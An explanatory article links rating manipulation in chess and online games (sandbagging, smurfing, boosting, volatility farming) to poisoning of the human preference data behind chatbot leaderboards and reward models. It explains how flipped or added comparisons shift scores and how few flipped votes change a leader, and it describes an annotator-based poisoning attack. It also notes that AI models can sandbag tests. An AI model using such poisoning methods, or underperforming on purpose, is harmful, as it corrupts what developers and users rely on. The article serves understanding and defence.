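# Rating fraud in competitive games and the poisoning of AI preference data

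## How ratings and reward models are learned from comparisons

A rating system uses comparisons to give each member of a group a number for its strength. A comparison is one recorded result between two members, such as the result of a game. Chess federations and online games use rating systems to rank players and find them even opponents. AI developers have adopted the same mathematics to rank chatbots, by asking people which of two answers is better, and to train chatbots on the same kind of choice.

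Ratings determine who earns titles, who plays whom and how AI products behave, so some people have a reason to falsify the comparisons behind them. Players lose on purpose, lend their accounts to stronger friends or agree on results in advance. The counterpart in AI is preference poisoning, which means adding false comparisons to training data to change what a model learns. How far a false comparison can move a score depends on how scores are calculated from comparisons and on who can report a comparison.

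### The Elo rating

Arpad Elo devised the best-known rating system for chess around 1960. An Elo rating changes after each game by the gap between the result and the result that the two ratings predicted. For players A and B with ratings R_A and R_B, the predicted score of A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

and the new rating of A is

R_A + K × (S_A − E_A),

where S_A is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and one half for a draw. The constant K sets the size of the step. The 400 fixes the scale: as Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, explain, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

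Suppose a player rated 1600 meets one rated 1400, with K = 32. The formula gives the favourite a predicted score of 0.76. The favourite therefore gains 32 × 0.24, or about 8 points, by winning and loses 32 × 0.76, or about 24, by losing. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. If both ratings are right, the favourite wins about 76 games in 100, and the gains cancel the losses. *Opponent Indifference in Rating Systems* (Bodwin and Zhang, 2022) makes it an axiom of any fair rating system that the expected rating change between two correctly rated players is zero.

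The balance holds only while both players try to win. A favourite who throws a game they would have won loses 24 points instead of gaining 8, and so ends up 32 points lower than if they had played honestly. Reversing one result shifts a player's rating by this same amount, K, whatever the opponent's rating.

FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, sets K at 40 for newcomers, 20 for most players below 2400 and 10 for anyone who has reached 2400. One reversed result therefore changes a newcomer's rating four times as much as a master's. FIDE also treats any rating difference above 400 points as 400 for players below 2650, so a favourite with K = 20 gains at least 1.6 points for beating even the weakest opponent. Other systems also adjust the size of rating changes to the player. Glicko-2, for example, has a volatility term that makes the changes larger when a player's strength is less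 certain.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the weight of a few results

The formula for the predicted score is older than Elo's system. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

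P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. One unit of r equals about 174 Elo points, but the two formulas are otherwise the same. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any prediction, so only the differences between scores matter.

Statisticians fit the model by maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores that make the recorded results most probable. In practice, they add up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the actual winners and adjust the scores until the sum stops rising. At that point, every player's predicted number of wins equals the actual number. With only two players, this condition determines the gap between their scores. If A won 60 of 100 games, the model must give A a 60% chance of winning, so the gap is 400 × log₁₀(60/40), or about 70 Elo points.

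If five of A's wins are reversed, the record becomes 55 to 45 and the gap falls by half, to 35 points. Ten reversals would eliminate it. The standard error of a gap estimated from 100 such games is also about 35 points, so someone who sees only the totals cannot tell five false results from luck. With more games, the same number of false results has less effect, because their share matters more than their number. If A had won 6,000 games of 10,000, the same five reversals would move the gap by about a third of a point.

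Real results do not quite follow the model. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) tested it on seven games, including chess, Go and tennis. If the model were true, ratings from a separate part of the data would not improve its predictions, but they did in all seven games. A variant of the test also rejected the model for votes between chatbots. Even so, Elo often predicted results better than more complicated systems, especially where each player had few games.

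On their error measure, where lower is better, always guessing 50% scores 0.693. Elo scored 0.639 on chess and 0.661 on the chatbot votes. Both scores are close to that of the constant guess, so a single surprising result is weak evidence of cheating in either chess or the chatbot votes.

### Updating after each game or fitting everything at once

Elo's update and the Bradley-Terry fit are two ways of doing the same calculation. Tang and colleagues show that Elo, the online method, takes one small step towards a better Bradley-Terry fit after each game, using that game alone. The batch method finds the scores that best fit all the results together.

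The order of games affects ratings only in the online method. Suppose two players start at 1500, with K = 32, and each beats the other once. The first winner rises to 1516 and is then the favourite, so losing the second game lowers that player's rating by 17.5 points, to 1498.5. The other player ends at 1501.5. A batch fit gives them equal scores because their records are the same.

The difference is small after two games but can grow over many. Boubdir and colleagues simulated 1,000 results between two language models and reshuffled their order. When the better model won 60% of the time or more, the ratings were stable. When the two were nearly equal, their ratings crossed repeatedly, and a single order could rank the weaker model higher. Averaging the ratings over at least 100 orders fixed this.

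Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between the answers of two chatbots, had the same problem. It first used online Elo, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the group that ran the site, reports considerable variability in those ratings. The group switched to a batch Bradley-Terry fit because it had the complete history of votes and because most chatbots, unlike chess players, do not improve or decline between games. The switch also gave the group more accurate confidence intervals. The site, now called Arena, explains in its notes that an online score adapts when conditions change but never converges, while a batch score converges to the true value if there is one. FIDE takes an approach between the two. It adds up a player's changes over a rating period before publishing a new rating, so the order of games matters from one list to the next but not within a period.

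The choice of method affects how long a false result lasts and how easily it can be removed. In an online system, its effect fades as the cheat plays more games. At K = 32, a player with undeserved points who then meets correctly rated opponents of similar strength loses about 5% of the surplus per game on average, and half of it within about fifteen games. At K = 10, losing half takes nearly fifty games. To keep the points, the cheat must keep cheating or stop playing. In a batch fit, a false comparison does not fade with time, and only further honest comparisons dilute it. However, an operator who identifies it can remove its effect completely by deleting it and refitting. An online system can't be repaired as cleanly, because the false points have already passed into the ratings of later opponents.

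### From ratings to reward models

Developers use comparisons to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' instructions. They then ask annotators, who may be paid or volunteers, which of two answers is better, and train a reward model on these comparisons. Finally, they adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

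A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a score. For each comparison the training data hold a prompt x, the answer the annotator chose, y_c, and the answer the annotator rejected, y_r. Training minimises

−log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ),

averaged over all comparisons. Inside the logarithm stands the Bradley-Terry probability that the chosen answer wins. Minimising the loss is therefore the same maximum-likelihood fit that rates players, except that a neural network works out each score from the text, where a chess rating is simply an entry in a list. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls this the default objective for reward models trained on such data.

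A false comparison changes a reward model's scores much as an upset changes chess ratings. Suppose the model scores the better answer one unit above the worse one, which gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning. A truthful comparison pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 0.27, the probability the model gave to the other outcome. A comparison with the winner reversed pulls them together with a strength of 0.73. The chess favourite's 8 and 24 points also come from subtracting the predicted probability from the actual result.

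*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts how often items are compared in chatbot rankings and in reward-model training. The Chatbot Arena data it describes had 130 chatbots and 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per chatbot. In reward-model training, an answer typically appears in only one comparison, so N answers give N/2 comparisons. Rating N answers separately would take at least on the order of N log N. Training still works because the network scores answers by their features, so what it learns from one answer carries over to similar ones. The effect of a false comparison also carries over and can reach answers that no annotator saw, and there is typically no second comparison of the same two answers to contradict it.

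Sun and colleagues also explain that the formula assumes each answer has a true value, each annotator judges it with some personal bias, and the differences in bias are independent draws from one fixed bell-shaped distribution. Under these assumptions, disagreement is noise that averages out. Annotators who have agreed to favour a certain kind of answer violate the independence assumption, and their errors add up.

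A reward model's scores are hard to check for poisoning because there is no outside scale to show whether they are too high. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding any constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged, and describes the reward model as a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device".

In the last step of RLHF, the chatbot answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Without this penalty, the chatbot tends to collapse into nonsense, according to *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023). Because the comparisons affect the chatbot in this step only through the reward model, the chatbot learns to give whatever answers that model scores highly,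 including those it scores highly by mistake.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in May 2023, trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. It calculates an answer's score by dividing the answer's probability under the chatbot by its probability under the starting model, taking the logarithm, and multiplying by a constant. It then uses that score in the same loss. DPO is simpler, as Lambert notes, but it starts from the same comparisons, and false comparisons can enter the data just as easily.

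At this stage of training, developers now use comparisons alongside reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. According to Lambert, preference training mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Annotators' judgments of those qualities are also the hardest to check.

### Who produces the result and who reports it

| | Chess tournament | Online game | Chatbot leaderboard | Reward-model training |
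|---|---|---|---|---|
| What carries the score | A player | An account | A chatbot | A single answer |
| Who produces the result | The two players | Whoever is using the two accounts | A visitor who judges two answers | An annotator who judges two answers |
| Who reports it | The arbiter | The game's server | The same visitor | The same annotator |
| Who gains from a false one | A player, or an opponent who takes payment | The account's owner, or a seller of accounts | The developer of the chatbot that rises | Anyone who wants the chatbot to behave in a certain way |

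In games, the rated players produce the result and someone else records it. To falsify the result, a cheat normally has to change what happens in the game, and a record of the moves often survives for others to examine. In preference data, an annotator who is not being rated judges which answer is better, and there is usually no fact to check that judgement against. An annotator who prefers the worse answer may be dishonest, careless or of a different opinion, and the record looks the same in each case.

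Annotators can also have a motive to misreport their preferences without being paid to. Wang and colleagues point to the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that under nearly every rule for choosing among three or more options, a voter can sometimes gain by misstating a preference. Similarly, an annotator with strong views on how a chatbot should talk may have reason to exaggerate them.

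### Adding comparisons and flipping them

The two main ways to poison preference data are to add comparisons and to flip labels, which means reversing the recorded winner of existing comparisons. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) treats a flip as two changes, removing a true result and adding its opposite. A flip is therefore more powerful than an added comparison. In the record of 60 wins to 40, halving the rating gap takes five flips or about nine added losses.

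Oyarhoseini and colleagues found the same order in real votes. Among 57,477 votes on 64 chatbots, flipping three votes, deleting five or adding nine was enough to change which chatbot came first. These numbers are close to the minimum for an attacker who can see all the data and pick the most influential votes. Up to 30 random changes hardly affected the overall ranking. A smaller dataset of 3,355 comparisons was less fragile. Changing its leader took 46 flips, and no addition of up to 5% of the data was enough.

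An attacker's access determines whether they can add comparisons or flip them. A visitor to a public voting site can only add them. A hired annotator who reports the opposite of their honest judgement in effect flips a comparison, because the false one takes the place of a truthful one. Someone who can edit the stored data can flip any comparison in it. Wang and colleagues designed their attack for an annotator, who can change the winner but not the text. Earlier attacks also planted a rare trigger word in the prompts, which requires control over the wording and leaves a mark that a reader of the data can find.

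## Playing below one's strength: sandbagging, extra accounts and boosting

A loss is the easiest false result to produce in a game. A player who wants to lose needs no accomplice and no access to the records, and the arbiter or server reports the result correctly. The result is a false comparison of the two sides only because the player intended to lose, which a table of results does not record.

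### Sandbagging, smurfing and boosting

Sandbagging means losing on purpose to lower one's rating and meet weaker opponents. The playing site Chess.com gives two motives in its help article *What is a Sandbagger?*. Some players want to enter tournaments for lower-rated players and win the prizes, and others want easy games from automatic matchmaking. (AI researchers also use "sandbagging" for models that underperform in tests on purpose.)

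A strong player can get the same easy games without losing on purpose by opening a second account, called a smurf, which starts with a newcomer's rating. In boosting, a stronger player uses someone else's account to raise its rating above its owner's strength. Players who smurf or boost usually try to win, so their results are genuine but appear under the wrong name.

A player whose rating is too low is much more likely to win a tournament against opponents with the same rating. Ignoring draws, a player of 1900 strength whose rating has fallen to 1500 has a 91% chance of beating an opponent correctly rated 1500, and a 62% chance of winning all five games of a short tournament against such opponents. Against opponents of equal strength, the chance of winning all five would be 3%.

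A player who loses every game to opponents with the same current rating will drop 400 points in 40 games if K, which sets the size of the rating step, is 20, and in 25 games if K is 32. Over the board, those losses take several tournaments, but an online player can resign each game after a few moves and finish in an afternoon.

A smurf's advantage shrinks as the account's rating rises. If a player whose true rating is 2000 starts a new account at 1500, with K = 32 and opponents matched to the account's rating, the player wins roughly nine in ten of the first 20 games, which brings the account to about 1750. It reaches 1900 after about 42 games. Glicko-2 shortens this period because it adjusts uncertain ratings in larger steps. A boosted account falls back at the same pace once its owner plays again.

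An honest slump can produce the same results as sandbagging. Players also lose because they are ill, out of practice or distracted, and these losses lower their ratings as much as deliberate ones. An official therefore needs evidence beyond the results to punish a sandbagger.

### The Li Haoyu case

FIDE ruled on such a case on 31 July 2025, and Chessdom's *Li Haoyu with a 6 months worldwide ban* (2025) includes the full text of the decision. The rating of Li, a Chinese player, had fallen from 2379 to 1979 within a year, and he had lost every game against rated opponents in two tournaments in August 2024. The Chinese Chess Association complained to FIDE the following month.

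TarjeiJS reports in *FIDE Bans Former Chinese Chess Prodigy For Sandbagging*, for Chess.com's news service, that the losing streak began with five games in a Chinese league and continued with eight in an open tournament, the Binhai Cup. Li lost 138 points in those 13 games, about a third of the total fall. The rest of the fall came earlier, mostly in two tournaments against much weaker opponents. In one, Li scored 2.5 out of 9 against players rated more than 400 points lower. FIDE's formula gives such a strong favourite an expected score of 0.92 points a game, or about 8.3 over nine games, so with K = 20 Li lost 116 points.

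The arbiter of the Binhai Cup reported that only two of Li's opponents were rated higher than he was and that Li had a lot of time left on the clock in every game he lost. Three investigators from FIDE's Fair Play Commission then asked Li to explain particular moves and the unused time. Li answered that he had tried his best in every game, had no reason to lose points and played fast to put opponents under pressure. He did not reply to the disciplinary chamber that later heard the case.

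The investigators also consulted Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who advises FIDE on cheating. Oxera's *Depiction of Computer move?* explains that Regan's method estimates an Elo rating from the quality of a player's moves and compares it with the player's actual rating. Regan called Li's play a "markedly weak performance". The investigators did not use his report in their conclusions, so the chamber left it out of its assessment.

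Instead, the investigators relied on four precedents from other sports. In one, the Court of Arbitration for Sport had accepted that a sports body may punish "presumed" match-fixing when nobody can prove actual fixing. The investigators said they were comfortably satisfied that Li had broken the rules. Comfortable satisfaction is the usual standard of proof in sports law, stricter than "more likely than not" and looser than the criminal standard.

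Two of the three members of the chamber went further and found sandbagging "beyond any reasonable doubt". They thought that Li's defence was illogical and that deliberate losing was the only plausible explanation for the results. They banned Li from rated chess worldwide for six months. FIDE's *List of Decisions* records the verdict and doesn't mention an appeal. According to TarjeiJS, this was probably FIDE's first sanction for sandbagging.

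The third member, Khaled Arfa, would have acquitted Li, who had played no competitive chess from 2012 to 2022. Arfa thought this break explained the decline. No rule forbids playing fast, and nobody had shown that Li wanted to enter events for weaker players. Arfa also quoted Regan's own warning that nobody had validated the model for extremely weak play and that its figures were "not for judgment".

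Arfa's point about the long break has some support from rating experts. Glickman (2026) explains in *Ratings Committee Report* that the US Chess ratings committee is considering how to treat returning players because an old rating may no longer match their strength. The break explains Li's fall less well because, according to TarjeiJS, Li beat a grandmaster rated 2575 on returning in 2022, and the steep fall began about a year later.

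A probability calculation would not have settled the disagreement, because the result depends on how well Li could still play, which was the point in dispute. The 138 points lost over 13 games imply that Li's rating made him a very slight favourite on average. If that rating was right, the chance of losing all 13 games, ignoring draws, was about 1 in 19,000. If his real strength had dropped 200 points below the rating, it was about 1 in 50. Moreover, officials examined these games because of the losing streak, and a federation with many thousands of players will see some very unlikely streaks by chance.

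Regan's estimate has a similar weakness when the play is bad. There are few innocent explanations for an adult suddenly playing far above their rating for a whole event, because players cannot find better moves just by wanting to. Playing far below one's rating requires no help and has many ordinary causes. A low estimate confirms that Li's moves were weak, which nobody denied, but does not show whether Li could have found better ones.

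The unused time is better evidence because a rusty player who is trying to win would normally think longer in a difficult position. TarjeiJS also reports that Li's game against the lowest-rated opponent (1790) ended on move 40 in a position that looked equal. The decision does not mention this, although poor form would explain a blunder more easily than it would explain resigning an equal position.

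### Rules that do not depend on intent

Federations and organisers can avoid proving intent by limiting how far a rating may fall or what a player may do with a fallen rating. *The US Chess Rating system* (Glickman and Doan, 2025) describes the rating floors used by US Chess, the American federation. The federation takes a player's highest established rating (one based on more than 25 games), subtracts 200 and rounds down to the next hundred. A player who once reached 1941 can therefore never fall below 1700. These floors run from 1200 to 2100, so most players in that range can lose at most 299 points from their peak.

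A floor reduces the profit from sandbagging but does not remove it. The player with a peak of 1941 can still drop to 1700 and enter a section for players under 1800. If they still play at 1941 strength, they have an 80% chance of winning each game against opponents rated 1700, and a 33% chance of winning five in a row. If they could drop 400 points and face opponents at that lower rating, their chance of winning five in a row would be 62%.

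A second kind of floor applies to prizewinners. Someone who wins $4,000 or more in a section for players under 1800 receives a floor of 1800 and cannot enter that section again. However, a contributor to the US Chess forum thread *Money Floors* writes that the federation can track such prizes only by self-reporting. The contributor adds that the CCA, which organises large tournaments, keeps its own floors to stop anyone from winning the same section repeatedly.

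Winning also raises a low rating quickly, because the American formula adds a bonus for unusually good results. Suppose a sandbagger rated 1700, whose record counts as 20 games, beats five different opponents rated 1700. The ordinary formula gives 80 points and the bonus adds about 58. The new rating of about 1838 is too high for the under-1800 section, so the player would have to lose games again before re-entering it.

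Floors create a problem for everyone else, because when a player at the floor loses, the winner gains points but the loser's rating stays the same, so the total number of points in the system grows. Glickman (2025), in *Ratings Committee Report*, writes that average ratings fell from the mid-1990s to 2000, when US Chess lowered its floors by 100 points without offsetting the change. In the 2026 report, Glickman still finds ratings clustering at floor-like values. Some of those players are probably overrated.

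Li's peak was 2395, so the American formula would have set a floor of 2100 and stopped his fall 121 points earlier, without an investigation. But if the decline was honest, the floor would have kept him overrated, and every opponent who beat him would have gained too many points.

Organisers can also restrict entry without changing a player's rating. According to Chessbio's glossary entry *Rating floor*, some events decide entry by a player's peak rating or by the highest rating in a given period. On Chess.com, an account whose rating has recently dropped too far cannot join rating-limited tournaments, according to a user named Martin_Stahl in the forum thread *Sandbagging, stallers etc pool*. Another user replies that players who have dropped 1,000 points or more within hours still get in. Neither gives data, so it is unclear how well the rule works.

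### What online platforms look for

Online platforms can watch how a player loses as well as how often. Chess.com advises its users to look for accounts that resign several games in a row after a few moves, or that give away the queen first to make the loss look like a blunder. A run of losses just before a tournament is another warning sign, especially if the player then plays far above their rating. Users can report such accounts to the site's fair-play team.

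Chess.com has published more about how it catches suspiciously strong players than about how it catches sandbaggers. *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com* reports that the company's system uses over 100 features of play and that about 85% of account closures happen without human review. The help article on sandbagging gives no comparable figures.

Honest players can get automatic warnings for losing. In *Accidental sandbagging*, Chess.com user mirolehtonen describes getting a sandbagging warning after disconnections and a series of losses, and then being unable to find opponents in arena tournaments. The free site Lichess warns players who resign very early that losing on purpose will lead to a ban. In *hey, look at this game i just played*, a user objected that the opponent who got this warning had probably just blundered on move 2. They were playing Chess960, a variant with a shuffled starting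 position, where early blunders are common.

A player's behaviour after losing points can help show why they lost them. Lichess players in arena tournaments may "berserk", giving up half their clock time for the chance of an extra tournament point. Doing so repeatedly is a legal way to lose rating. In the thread *sandbaggers are ruining the lower rated tournaments*, a participant who appears to be a moderator says that anyone who does this and then wins a tournament for players under 1300 will get a warning, and that repeating it will earn a mark on their account. In *Cheating*, a Lichess blogger writes that the site usually reserves this mark for cheating and rating manipulation.

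Proving smurfing depends less on the quality of play than on showing that two accounts belong to one person. Valve, which runs the team game Dota 2, announced in early September 2023 that it had permanently banned 90,000 smurf accounts. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve bans thousands of Dota 2 smurfing accounts, threatens greater future punishments* quotes the company as having "traced every single one" to a main account. WIN.gg's *Dota 2 starts massive smurf ban wave* speculates that Valve used IP addresses. The total does not show how many smurfs escaped or how many bans were mistaken.

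Valve had banned smurfing earlier, but more cautiously. It reserved bans for cases of "extremely high confidence" and matched other suspected smurfs against each other, according to the gaming site MGG. Matching them together limits the harm to beginners and harms a wrongly suspected player less than a ban would. Mein-MMO's *Who “smurfs” must now expect a ban in Dota 2* reports that Valve also threatened the main accounts of people who sold or boosted accounts. PC Gamer's *Valve banned 90,000 smurf accounts from Dota 2* reports that the 2023 announcement extended this threat to smurfs, with penalties up to a permanent ban. Smurfs can immediately replace a banned free account, but they may lose years of progress if their main account is banned.

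### Behavioural fingerprints and boosting

In boosting, someone else plays on an existing account, so a platform can look for a sudden change in style. Lee and Kim (2026), in *You Are Not My Teammate*, tested this idea on League of Legends, a game between two teams of five. They collected ranked matches from the Korean server between January and March 2026 and kept 100 accounts with at least 35 matches each.

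Lee and Kim summarised each account's play in 12 numbers, which they call a behavioural fingerprint. The numbers cover how varied the player's choice of characters was, how often they played each of the five positions, how much they collected in the first ten minutes, how much effort they put into making the map visible, and their part in fights. Lee and Kim adjusted most of the performance measures for position because support players, for instance, normally collect fewer resources than others.

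For each account, they compared the latest five matches with the 20 before them by putting all 12 numbers on a common scale and calculating the distance between the two fingerprints. The average distance was 3.19. An algorithm that finds the bend in the curve of all the distances set the threshold at 4.62, and 15 of the 100 accounts were above it.

To test the method, ten players deliberately changed their style for at least five ranked matches, for example by fighting less and collecting more. The method flagged eight of them, but with so small a sample, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 94%.

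None of the ten accounts changed hands, and nobody confirmed boosting in any of the 15 flagged accounts. The experiment therefore shows that the method reacts to a change of style, but not that it finds boosters. Lee and Kim acknowledge that their instructions may have shaped the changes they measured. A real booster might be easier to spot because of the difference in skill, or harder to spot because the booster imitates the owner's choice of characters and positions.

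Lee and Kim also compared different accounts and found that their fingerprints were 5.18 apart on average when built from five matches and 4.50 apart when built from 20. If these distances are on the same scale as the scores, replacing one typical player with another would produce a score close to the threshold of 4.62, and many substitutions would go undetected. Distances within accounts were much smaller, at most 3.29 on average, but those comparisons used overlapping sets of matches, which makes an account look more consistent than it is.

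False alarms are a larger problem when boosting is rare. Suppose 10 accounts in 1,000 are boosted and the method catches 80% of them. If it also flags 15% of the honest accounts, it will flag 8 boosted accounts and about 150 honest ones, so only 5% of the flagged accounts will be boosted. Lee and Kim therefore propose the method as a first filter for further investigation. They warn that it works best for brief misuse, because after about 25 matches the booster's play fills both the recent and the earlier record.

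### Trusted accounts in paid annotation

In preference data the scores belong to the answers, so annotators have no rating of their own to lower. Their accounts, however, have passed identity checks and perhaps skill tests, and can lose access to work if the quality of their judgments drops. The nearest equivalents to the frauds above are selling such an account, returning under another one after a ban, and judging honestly until trusted and then lying.

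Reporters for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups that traded annotator accounts, mainly for Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. Outlier pays according to local wages, so a worker in Kenya or India can earn more through a European or American account. A residential proxy, which routes traffic through a household's internet connection, hides the worker's real location.

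One dealer with a Kenyan phone number tried to open an Outlier account using a reporter's Spanish number and asked for the reporter's details. The reporter stopped when the platform asked for photo identification. The dealer said he obtained ten working accounts a day. Another seller took $100 for an account, demanded $50 more and never delivered, so some of the accounts advertised for sale are scams.

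Renting accounts is also common. The reporters advertised for people to work on an account in return for 40% of its earnings, and six people in Kenya responded. One of them said the owner of a Canadian account paid him 50%. Another, who claimed to run a team of workers, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts for fraud. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor's identity and monitors behaviour in real time, but did not say whether it could be certain who was doing the work.

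Other reports suggest that the trade is widespread. Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real or fake AI-training accounts, according to Briefly's *AI training is booming*. *How TikTok Killed the Outlier AI Hustle* (Ukoh, 2026), an opinion piece, describes how video creators in Nigeria taught viewers to evade Outlier's location checks. In response, the company demanded government identification and froze thousands of accounts, including those of experienced annotators.

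This trade reaches the kind of work that produces preference data. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on over 50 in-depth interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors. Nearly all of them helped to train language models, for example by writing prompts or evaluating outputs.

The motive in all these reports is pay, and none of them describes a buyer who submitted false comparisons on purpose. Buyers also have a reason to do good work. One Kenyan worker told AlgorithmWatch that accounts got suspended for poor work. A skilled worker on a rented account may give better answers than its owner would, much as a booster plays better than the owner of a game account.

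The trade in accounts still undermines the assumption that each account represents one independent, vetted person. If one person runs 40 accounts, that person's tastes count 40 times, even if every answer is sincere. Someone who did want to poison the data could buy accounts that had already passed the entry checks. Checking identity documents offers limited protection, because the documents are genuine but belong to someone other than the person using the account.

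Closer surveillance would catch more of this, but it would also burden honest workers. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria on 27 October 2026 about Outlier's tracking and identity checks. Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. Regulators have not ruled on the complaints.

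Tracing accounts to people would help against annotators who return after a ban, as it did against smurfs in Dota 2. Behavioural fingerprints could help detect the sale of an account, since the new user may type, pause and choose differently. Neither method is much use against an annotator who keeps the same account and habits but starts to lie.

An overall accuracy score would also fall slowly for such an annotator. If 200 honest answers all match the platform's checks and the next 20 are all false, the account still shows 91% accuracy. Comparing recent answers with earlier ones would reveal the change sooner, but only if the platform can tell that the recent answers are wrong. Gold questions, which are test comparisons with a known right answer, work for this only if the annotator cannot recognise them.

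A sandbagger also has to play well eventually, to collect a prize or enjoy easy wins, and the sudden improvement can reveal that the earlier losses were deliberate. An annotator who lies to change a chatbot's behaviour doesn't run this risk, because the false answers themselves produce the change and the annotator never has to give honest ones.

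## Rating rules that make losing on purpose pay

A sandbagger gives up rating points to get weaker opponents. Under some rating rules, a player who loses on purpose can later reach a higher rating than they would have by playing honestly, because the losses make later wins earn more points.

### How erratic results enlarge later updates

Glicko-2 keeps three numbers for each player: a rating, a rating deviation (RD) that measures how uncertain the rating is, and a volatility that measures how erratic the player's results have been. A player's true strength should lie within two RDs of the rating about 95% of the time, so between 1750 and 1950 for a player with a rating of 1850 and an RD of 50.

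In *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, the system's inventor, Glickman (2000), explains that results out of line with a player's rating may mean the player's strength has suddenly changed. The rating should then move faster until the results become consistent again.

Glicko-2 updates a rating once per rating period, which may contain several games. If the results were more surprising than chance and the current RD would explain, the volatility σ rises, and otherwise it falls. The system then adds (174σ)² to RD² to allow for changes in strength, and reduces RD again because the new games bring information. Against opponents whose own ratings are precise, each game moves the rating by about

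(RD² / 174) × (S − E),

where S is the result and E the predicted score. RD²/174 therefore does the work of Elo's constant K. An RD of 60 corresponds to a K of about 21, and an RD of 120 to one of about 83.

Topcoder, a programming contest site, also tracks volatility and uses it to multiply rating changes. Its contests rank hundreds of people at once, so one very good or very bad placing can raise a competitor's volatility considerably.

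### Farming volatility

Bodwin and Zhang describe the exploit in three steps. The player first loses many games, until the opponents are so weak that the player can win or lose at will. The player then alternates wins and losses, which keeps the rating roughly stable while the volatility climbs. Finally, the player plays to win, and each win now adds far more points than it would have at the start.

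Suppose a Glicko-2 system updates ratings after every five games and always matches players with opponents of the same current rating. For a player with a steady record and a volatility of 0.06, five wins in a row add about 22 points. If the player then alternates between winning all five games in one rating period and losing all five in the next, the volatility doubles after about 70 periods, and five wins add about 43 points. The volatility grows faster as it rises, so after another 25 periods it reaches 0.3, and five wins add about 90 points.

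This calculation uses 1.2, near the top of the usual range, for the constant that controls how quickly volatility can change. At 0.5, the first doubling alone would take about 400 periods, or 2,000 games. Volatility would also grow much more slowly if the system updated after every game. A single win or loss against an equal opponent would then slightly lower it, because neither result is surprising, so a farmer would have to lose to weaker opponents or beat stronger ones to raise it.

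High volatility makes the farmer's rating swing further from true strength. In the example, an honest player's rating is typically off by about 28 points, and the farmer's by about 63. Because the farmer is no stronger than before, further play still tends to remove undeserved points, and the larger rating changes remove them faster. The farmer therefore profits by stopping at a peak, or if a reward depends on reaching a certain rating only once.

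Players used the exploit in the battle league of the mobile game Pokémon Go, which, according to Bodwin and Zhang, runs on a version of Glicko-2. The league rewarded players for reaching ranks that required certain ratings. For example, Pokémon GO's *GO Battle League Season 3 begins Monday, July 27, 2020* (2020) mentions a new avatar pose for everyone who had reached rank 10. The announcement lists many changes for the new season, but none to how the league calculates ratings.

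Ebtekar and Liu (2021), in *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions*, describe the same flaw in Topcoder's system and simulate how much a top competitor known as "tourist" could have gained from it. They applied Topcoder's formula to tourist's real results from Codeforces, a rival contest site. With honest results throughout, the final rating was 3284.

In the manipulated version, the competitor played normally for 45 rounds. For the next 45, the simulation put them in last place whenever their rating was above 2975 and otherwise kept the real result. They then played normally for 15 more rounds and finished at 3807, a gain of 523 points.

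The gain was probably so large because this competitor usually finished near the top. Someone who keeps winning whole contests rarely gets a result that lowers their rating, so larger steps mostly mean larger gains. The simulation stopped 15 rounds after the last deliberate loss, so it does not show how long the extra points would have lasted.

### Ratings that never reward a loss

A rating system prevents this exploit if it is monotonic, meaning that a better past result can never lower a player's current rating. Elo with a fixed K has this property for a fixed series of opponents. A player who gains an extra rating point today gains slightly less from later games, but at ordinary values of K this reduction never cancels the whole point.

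Ebtekar and Liu wanted a system that responds faster to erratic players, as Glicko-2 does, without rewarding losses. Their Elo-MMR works in two stages. After each contest, it estimates a performance score for every participant, which is the strength at which the participant's expected rank would equal their actual rank. It then sets the player's rating μ to the value that solves

w₀(μ − p₀) + Σ aₖ tanh((μ − pₖ) / bₖ) = 0,

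where pₖ is the performance in contest k, and p₀ combines the starting rating with the player's older ratings. The function tanh rises steadily from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends. Every contest pulls the rating towards that day's performance, but the flattening limits the pull of a freak result.

The constants w₀, aₖ and bₖ are positive and depend on how many contests the player has entered and how long ago, but not on how well the player did. Raising any one performance pₖ therefore makes the left side smaller, and μ has to rise to bring it back to zero. The higher rating then raises the performance estimate for the next contest, so the benefit carries forward. In Glicko-2 and Topcoder, by contrast, a bad result changes the weight of later results, and farmers exploit this.

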